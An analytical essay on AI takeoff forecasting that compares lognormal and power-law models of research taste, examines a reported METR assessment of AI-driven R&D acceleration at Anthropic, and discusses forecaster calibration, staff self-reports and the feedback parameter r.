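Suppose the one-in-a-thousand researcher has 4 times the median researcher's taste. If taste is lognormal, this researcher is 3.09 standard deviations above the median on a log scale, and the one-in-a-million researcher is 4.75 above it. The one-in-a-million researcher therefore has 4^(4.75/3.09), or about 8.4, times the median taste. If taste follows a power law above the median, the share of researchers with more than x times the median taste is 0.5 × x^(−a). Setting this share to 0.001 at x = 4 gives a = 4.48, and the one-in-a-million researcher then has about 19 times the median taste.

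| Researcher | Lognormal | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| One in 100 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| One in 1,000 | 4 | 4 |
| One in a million | 8.4 | 19 |
| One in a billion | 15 | 87 |
| One in 10^20 | 64 | 25,000 |

The last row is the AI Futures Project's "superintelligent AI researcher". Its gap above the top human is twice the gap between the top human and the median, which puts it 9.3 standard deviations above the median. If research ability were normally distributed, we would not expect any of the roughly 10^11 people who have ever lived to be that far above the median.

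Selection can produce a result between the two. If AI companies hired only the top 0.1% of a normally distributed population, their staff would come from the far end of the bell curve, so ability among them would not be normally distributed. If the one-in-a-thousand employee is then set at 4 times the median employee, the one-in-a-million employee is at 13 times the median. The distribution of ability among researchers could therefore have a fairly heavy tail even if ability in the whole population is normal and every standard deviation has the same effect.

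The AI Futures Project has a little evidence about the distribution's shape within the human range, from a survey with 12 responses. The relevant measure is the gain in taste per standard deviation from the 90th percentile to the top researcher, divided by the gain per standard deviation from the median to the top. A lognormal predicts a ratio of 1, and the power law in the table predicts about 1.27. The median ratio in the survey was 1.01 if the top researcher is the best of 1,000, and 0.95 if they are the best of 100. This favours the lognormal, although a modeller on the project recommended taking the survey with "a huge grain of salt".

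Even perfect data on a thousand researchers wouldn't settle how taste is distributed among rarer, better ones. A pure power law describes ordinary researchers badly, because it gives even the worst of them 86% of the median's taste. But a modeller could use the lognormal for 999 researchers in every 1,000 and attach a power-law tail for the rest. That curve would pass every test on ordinary researchers and still put the one-in-a-million researcher at 19 times the median.

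### AI above the human range

A larger sample of humans would help estimate how good a one-in-a-million researcher is, but AI isn't drawn from the human population. The forecast depends on how research taste grows with effective compute, and the human distribution is only an intermediate step in estimating that. Changing the distribution without changing the rest of the calculation can therefore give strange results.

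Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* describes two ways to measure AI's progress. One assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute improves an AI's rank by a factor of 20, so one in 1,000 becomes one in 20,000. The other assumes a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations. Its author prefers standard deviations, because rank seems to understate progress at and beyond the top of the human range. The next table starts with an AI that matches the one-in-a-thousand researcher and shows how much its taste improves after six tenfold increases, the shortest distance to effective limits in Forethought's model:

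| Gain from each tenfold increase | Lognormal taste | Power-law taste |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 standard deviations | 25 times | 60,000 times |
| 20 times better rank | 5 times | 55 times |

A lognormal with progress measured in standard deviations and a power law with progress measured by rank give answers within about a factor of two of each other. Both make taste grow by the same percentage with each tenfold increase. The absurd figure of 60,000 comes from using a power law with progress measured in standard deviations, which makes each further standard deviation worth more than the last. A modeller who noticed that scientists' output has a heavy tail and changed only the taste curve would get this combination by accident.

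The value of better taste also depends on how common exceptionally good experiments are. In *Pseudocode for the model*, an undated design for a takeoff simulation, a team with taste T picks T experiments at random and runs the best one. The experiments' values are lognormal. If their log-spread is 1, the best of 4 is typically worth 2.7 times a median experiment, and the best of 64 about 10 times. Under a power law that gives the same figure for the best of 4, the best of 64 is worth 28 times a median experiment. So even a complete description of researchers wouldn't determine how far better selection could speed up research.

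Another commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* questioned whether taste is a general ability, and described it as a set of rules of thumb about which experiments will be informative. On this view, researchers build up taste by running experiments, and it goes out of date as the field moves on. An AI can get a head start by reading every textbook, but after that its taste depends on how many experiments it sees and how much it learns from each. This seems at least partly right, and it would make computing power for experiments more important than the model assumes. Fast progress could also make taste go out of date sooner.

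### A neutral default

The modellers can reply that a constant gain per standard deviation is a neutral default. Gains could be larger above the human range, since the first AI to get there may find many ideas that no one before it could reach. They could also be smaller, because no researcher can do better than always picking the best experiment. The AI Futures Model includes a limit on taste, so its gains eventually shrink. Without strong evidence either way, keeping the gain constant until then is a reasonable central guess, and the small survey supports it within the human range.

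However, the default is neutral only on the scale the modeller has chosen. Assuming a constant gain for each twentyfold improvement in rank sounds just as neutral, but it implies a power law. A central guess also doesn't describe the range of possibilities, as a distribution would. Lifland, Halstead and Kokotajlo choose different slopes and multipliers, but they use the same formula, and none of their choices allows the gain per standard deviation to start increasing beyond the level of the top human.

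A modeller could allow for that possibility by adding one more input, the gain per standard deviation above the one-in-a-thousand researcher. If that researcher has a taste of 4 and the gain stays at 1.57, the superintelligent AI researcher has a taste of 64. A gain of 1.3 lowers this to 20, and a gain of 2 raises it to 290. The range for this input would be a guess, but so is the current model's implicit assumption that the gain stays constant until taste nears its limit.

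This guess about the shape of the curve matters much less for forecasting when extremely powerful AI will arrive than for forecasting how fast progress will be once AI is better than the best human researchers. METR expects growth in computing power and automation to produce extremely powerful AI by about 2035 even without superhuman research taste.

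## How the distributions compare with measured research speed

Most distributions in takeoff models describe a stage that AI hasn't reached, when it does nearly all AI research. But AI already does some of that research, and in November 2026 METR estimated how much faster one leading company, Anthropic, was improving its models. Modellers can check at least the early part of their forecasts against that estimate.

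### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

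The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty jointly from the benchmark results. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a guide to the method, reports that Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The test for acceleration fits two straight lines to the scores over time and divides the later line's slope by the earlier line's.

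METR's ratio was 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made about two years of progress in one. Anthropic had published a ratio of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in the models' scores, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Measuring the speed-up requires choosing a distribution of task difficulty because the index has no natural unit. An assumption that spreads out the hardest tasks also stretches the gaps between the newest models.

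The ratio also falls to 1.4 if the data include models from all developers. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

After weighing all this with the interviews and evidence it couldn't publish, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or 3 times wouldn't surprise them. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest. Indexes like this one have sped up before for reasons that had little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI found acceleration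 in three of four measures of AI capabilities and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it said this evidence could help competitors go faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR, so publishing it might not have settled the question. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of the METR team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

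A companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), has an example of a public statement that left out the uncertainty in an estimate. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a lot but had not yet doubled the pace. As Brinsa recounts, the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. With a central estimate that close to 2, the chance that the true figure is above 2 can't be small, but the public wording left that chance out.

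### A range that is symmetric in ratios

METR's three rounded numbers, 1.3, "around twice" and 3, are consistent with several distribution shapes. The range is nearly symmetric in ratios, since 2 is about 1.5 times 1.3 and 3 is 1.5 times 2. A lognormal with a median of 2 would have this symmetry, but so would a log-uniform distribution or any other that is symmetric on the log scale. A normal distribution centred on 2.15 also fits, because 1.3 and 3 are equally far from 2.15, which is still "around twice".

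METR didn't attach a probability to the range either. The next table shows how much depends on what "wouldn't surprise us" means:

| Reading of "1.3 to 3" | Shape | Chance that progress hasn't sped up | Chance of more than 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% interval | Lognormal | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 80% interval | Lognormal | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| 50% interval | Lognormal | 14% | 13% |
| 80% interval | Normal | 4.2% | 0.3% |

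Switching from a lognormal to a normal changes the chance of more than 4 times about as much as switching from an 80% to a 90% interval does, and reading the range as a 50% interval changes it more than either. The statistical interval, 1.5 to 2.8, isn't symmetric in ratios, because its upper end is 1.47 times the estimate and the estimate is only 1.27 times the lower end. It is closer to symmetric in reciprocals, which makes sense for a quotient of two slopes if much of the error is in the denominator.

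METR's range describes its uncertainty about one company in one month, so it doesn't show what shape of distribution a modeller should use for the input in Davidson and Houlden's model, which is the speed-up once AI has replaced every human researcher. But it can be used to check that distribution's bounds. Davidson and Houlden assume that software provides half of recent progress. If so, and if compute is still growing as before, an overall pace of 1.7 times means that software is improving at 2.4 times its old rate. Their distribution starts at 2 and has about 7% of its probability below 2.4. AI that can do all the research should speed it up more than today's AI does, unless the easy gains run out first, so the lower bound now looks too low. At the bottom of METR's range, however, software has sped up by only about 1.5 times, which is consistent with a lower bound of 2.

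### The forecasts it surprised

The figure of 1.7 comes from Lifland and colleagues, who needed the part of the acceleration due to AI to compare it with their model. One way to get close to it is to give AI 80% of the increase on the log scale, which makes 2^0.8, or 1.74. Other readings of METR's evidence give quite different answers:

| Increase in Anthropic's rate of progress | Part due to AI, if AI's share is 80% | Part due to AI, if AI's share is 50% |
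|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (low end of METR's range) | 1.23 | 1.14 |
| 1.4 times (all developers' models included) | 1.31 | 1.18 |
| 1.9 times (main benchmark result) | 1.67 | 1.38 |
| 2 times (METR's overall judgement) | 1.74 | 1.41 |
| 3 times (high end of METR's range) | 2.41 | 1.73 |

Mowshowitz reported that Kokotajlo had given the acceleration about a 4% chance. Specifically, Kokotajlo's August distribution gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026. The AI Futures Model produced that distribution from his inputs, before any adjustment by hand. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The first two rows of the table roughly match Greenblatt's forecast.

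The group moved its forecasts much earlier. In August, even Kokotajlo gave only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. A company would prefer such an AI, used alone, to a team of the best human researchers without AI. In November, everyone in the group thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. METR's report was the biggest single reason for the change. Mowshowitz, who also expects fast progress, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

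Lifland and colleagues used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report, as an exponential | mid-2028 |
| Keep only model runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

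The last method gave a later date when runs also had to have a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because the remaining runs were accelerating more slowly.

Filtering makes a forecast depend more on the shape of a distribution's tail. If an outcome had a 4% chance, the filter discards at least 96% of the runs, and the new forecast comes entirely from the tail of the original distribution. Suppose two modellers both had a median speed-up of 1.25 for November and a 4% chance of 1.7 or more, but the first used a lognormal for the speed-up and the second used a lognormal for the extra speed (the speed-up minus 1). The difference would hardly have mattered until they learned that the speed-up was at least 1.7. The first modeller would then give a 9% chance that it is at least 2, and the second would give 23%. The early dates from the filtered model therefore depend on a part of the distribution that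 modellers had little reason to get right. The surviving runs also typically had AI with the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, which fits badly with Anthropic's TASTE results.

### What one 4% event can show

A 4% forecast can be correct even if the event happens. A forecaster who gives 25 events a 4% chance each should expect about one of them to occur. Judging a model by a single event requires a rival model and the likelihood ratio, which is the event's probability under the rival divided by its probability under the model being judged.

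The August model gave the speed-up a 4% chance, but how much this should lower confidence in the model also depends on the chance the rival gave it. Suppose someone was 90% confident in the August model, and the rival gave the speed-up a 40% chance. The likelihood ratio is 10 in the rival's favour, so odds of 9 to 1 for the August model become 9 to 10, and confidence in it falls to 47%. If the rival had given the speed-up only an 8% chance, the ratio would be 2 and confidence would fall to 82%.

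The speed-up of 1.7 is METR's uncertain estimate, not a direct observation, and METR might have reported much the same if the true figure were lower. In an invented example, METR had a 60% chance of reporting a result like this if the speed-up was at least 1.7, and a 10% chance if it wasn't. The report then had a 12% chance under the August model (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) and a 30% chance under the rival. The likelihood ratio drops from 10 to 2.5, so someone who started out 90% confident in the August model should still be 78% confident in it. That person should also think there is only about a one-in-three chance that the speed-up reached 1.7. Lifland and colleagues evidently trust METR more than this, and they had other evidence of faster progress, but the example shows how much of the revision depends on METR being right.

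The forecasters' surprises can't be counted as independent evidence, because they all came from one measurement of one event at one company, and the forecasters influenced each other. Lifland, Halstead and Kokotajlo use the same model, and Kokotajlo had lengthened his doubling time for the coding speed-up partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. It would therefore be wrong to multiply their probabilities, which for four forecasts of 4% would give about 1 in 400,000. If METR has overestimated the speed-up, the same mistake surprised all of them.

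A forecaster is calibrated if events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, and checking this takes many forecasts about different things. Todd (2026) scores 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated the speed of progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

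Todd reports that in August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September 2026. He also gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem comparable in standing to the Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2027, and he now thinks AI solved one in September 2026. Three of his five formal forecasts with intervals contained the outcome, and in the other two, progress was much faster than he expected. If those were 80% intervals and the questions were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would have a 26% chance of missing at least two, so his score alone is weak evidence that the intervals were too narrow.

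The misses go in the same direction partly because progress sped up in 2024. Todd says many of his early forecasts were halfway between the old trend and the new one. But most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now.

The AI Futures Project has erred in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that quantitative measures were moving at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. According to Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, their estimate of AI's help with research was 17% of what the scenario predicted. By then the AI Futures Project's newer model already predicted smaller speed-ups before full automation, which was a large part of why its dates were later. If METR is right, the speed-up is now five months ahead of the scenario. Lowering the predicted speed-ups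 was reasonable at the time, but it left the project's distribution too low eleven months later.

### Evidence from other companies

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The lab's internal index had risen at a steady pace even though AI wrote most of its production code, and a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In an interview that The News International covered in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

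These statements may conflict less than they seem to. Because ideas get harder to find, AI could be supplying a lot of the research effort while the index rises no faster than before. DeepMind and METR both used the historical rate as their baseline, rather than what would have happened without AI. Kavukcuoglu gave no figure, though, so the October report remains the better evidence about the pace.

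OpenAI also published more data than Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a metric similar to METR's main one. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March.

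That second result gives a rough test of METR's model with eight inputs. In that model, the share of tasks AI can do follows a logistic curve, so the odds (the share AI can do divided by the share it can't) grow exponentially if effective compute does. Under METR's range for the slowness of automation, the odds initially grow by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.5 a year. OpenAI's odds grew by a factor of 2.85 in seven months, or about 6 a year, which is slightly faster than the top of the range. The test is rough because success on tasks that researchers choose to hand over is different from the share of all research that AI can do. Still, METR's triangular distribution gives almost no probability to values near its ends, so it may need a longer tail on the fast side.

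Ramez Naam uses the same kind of data to argue that forecasters are much too optimistic. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real research tasks that take about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates that convert index scores into METR's time horizon are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-world horizon lengthened far more slowly from June to October than those estimates predict.

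Part of the gap arises because METR's task lengths are for a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist can be up to ten times as fast. A tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. The slow growth is a bigger problem for forecasts, because exponential growth would quickly make up for a constant factor but not for a slower rate. Any forecast that turns benchmark scores into dates for full automation should probably allow for this with a longer tail toward later dates.

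Naam's critique is less damaging to METR's estimate of the speed-up, because his figures measure what AI does on its own, and Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. A researcher with an assistant that is reliable for only 16 minutes at a time can still try many more ideas in a week. Naam's objection about the causes of the acceleration is stronger. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it, and adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. If AI accounts for 50% of the acceleration instead of 80%, the speed-up due to AI is a factor of about 1.4.

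One company's rate has nearly doubled, another's has risen a little and a third's hasn't changed. Some of these differences may be real, so a modeller shouldn't treat the results as three estimates of one number. A model of the leading developer needs that developer's value. But the highest of three noisy results tends to be too high by chance, and most of the November forecasts rely on the highest.

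### What staff say about their own speed

Several forecasts start from how much faster researchers and engineers believe AI makes them:

| When | Who and what | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Published February 2026 | METR's study of developers working with and without AI | 1.04 to 1.2 |
| Start of 2026, then a few months later | Outside estimate for research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.4, then 1.6 |
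| March 2026 | METR's survey, value of respondents' own work | 2 |
| April 2026 | Anthropic staff, coding | 4 |
| October 2026 | Anthropic staff, own work with the best internal model | about 12 |

The outside estimate is from *My picture of the present in AI*. The figure of 12 comes from informal emoji polls of staff, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Someone who saves hours of typing may still have to wait for a training run.

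The April figure is a geometric mean, calculated by averaging the logarithms of the answers and converting the result back. For five invented answers of 1.2, 1.5, 2, 4 and 20, the arithmetic mean is 5.7, the geometric mean is 3.1 and the median is 2. If the highest answer changes from 20 to 100, the arithmetic mean rises to 21.7, but the geometric mean rises only to 4.3. This makes the geometric mean a good choice for a lopsided set of answers, and if they are lognormally distributed, it estimates the median. But if a company's total output is the sum of everyone's output, it depends on the arithmetic mean, so the geometric mean may not be the right average for a company.

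The gap between the median and the mean can also help in choosing a distribution's shape. A LessWrong post by wunan quotes self-reported speed-ups from heavy users of AI, with a median of 2 and a mean above 3. A lognormal with those values has a log-spread of at least 0.9, and at 0.9 it implies that 22% of these users think AI slows them down, which is hard to believe. A lognormal for the extra speed (the speed-up minus 1) fits the same median and mean without any answers below 1, and puts 80% of people between 1.2 and 5.5. This is the better default for a speed-up that can't plausibly be below 1.

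These distributions show how staff differ from one another, but a forecast needs the uncertainty about one number for the whole company, so none of them should go straight into a model. Asking more people reduces the error in the average, but it doesn't remove a bias they share. METR found in its May 2026 survey that its own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR criticized a staff survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, among other things. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, asks exactly what question produced the April figure and how long people spent answering it. The METR study at the top of the table is biased toward understating how much AI helps, because developers who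 expected it to help a lot were less willing to take part.

Lifland and colleagues argued that even if survey answers are biased, their trend should still be informative unless the bias is growing. The speed-up reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the extra speed grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Their argument holds if people exaggerate the extra speed by a constant factor. If people instead exaggerate the whole multiplier by, say, 1.2, the true values are 1.04 and 3.3, and the extra speed doubled about every five weeks. If the bias grew, the true doubling time was longer than the surveys suggest. For example, if the first answer was accurate but the true figure in April was 2, the doubling time was 3.5 months. The bias therefore affects the distributions for both the doubling time and today's speed-up, so a modeller should sample the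 two together.

Kwa has tried to avoid self-reports by estimating research speed from how much code Anthropic's staff produce, but this also requires assumptions. If researchers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of code needs a fixed amount of that work, even instant coding could only double their output of code. A larger increase would mean either that AI also speeds up the other work or that people now write code they wouldn't have bothered with before.

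The highest self-reports don't contradict METR. In the growth equation, making every researcher 12 times as fast multiplies software progress by 12^α, or 3.5 if α is 0.5. If software provides half of progress, the overall pace rises to 2.2 times its original level. If the extra labour is more like having additional researchers, the exponent is 0.3 and the overall pace is 1.55 times the original. Halving the self-report to 6 lowers these figures only to 1.7 and 1.4. If the labour speed-up is lognormal, raising it to the power 0.5 also halves the log-spread, so a very uncertain survey can still give a fairly narrow distribution for software progress. The modeller also needs a distribution for the exponent, which the surveys don't provide.

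### What the speed-up implies for r

Progress can double in speed even if r is not above 1. Anthropic's compute is still growing, people still direct the research, and AI's share of the work is rising. These conditions can accelerate progress for a while, even if progress at a fully automated company with a fixed stock of computers would slow down. METR's estimate therefore can't simply replace the distribution for r.

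Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three stages and asks what the evidence implies for each. The first is how much extra research labour a company gets from a more capable model. Anthropic's index rose by about two years' worth of progress, which seems to have produced much more extra labour than Davidson would have expected, so he now thinks this stage is much stronger than he did before.

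The second stage requires extra labour to increase total research effort despite limited compute for experiments. Davidson strengthened this stage only slightly. Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that labour barely helps unless compute keeps pace, but not against the more moderate view that a shortage of compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. He finds the moderate view more plausible. Some algorithmic improvements may also appear only when researchers can train at a larger scale.

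The last stage is how much a given research effort improves the models. METR thought that causes other than AI contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, and some of it may have come from progress being easier than expected. Davidson takes this as a sign that returns to effort are a bit higher than he had believed.

Davidson calls the result a moderate update towards accelerating progress, says it "could still go either way", and gives no new number for r. His earlier derivation with Houlden gives a sense of what a moderate update might do. One step multiplied r by 2, a compromise between evidence for a factor of 1.7 and evidence for 2.5. Using 2.5 instead raises the median of r from 1.2 to 1.5. If the range still extends a factor of 3 either side of the median, the chance that r is above 1 rises from 58% to about 68%. Evidence about 1.5 times as likely if r is above 1 as if it isn't would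 have the same effect on that chance.

Given METR's result, the three stages are no longer independent, even if a modeller originally drew them that way. Davidson points out that anyone who doubts that AI produced much extra labour must attribute the faster progress to stronger returns to effort, unless hiring or compute for experiments also sped up. Keeping only the draws consistent with METR's result would therefore leave a negative correlation between the first stage and the last. A modeller who instead raised each stage's median separately and kept the draws independent would count the same speed-up twice, making the distribution for r too high and too wide.
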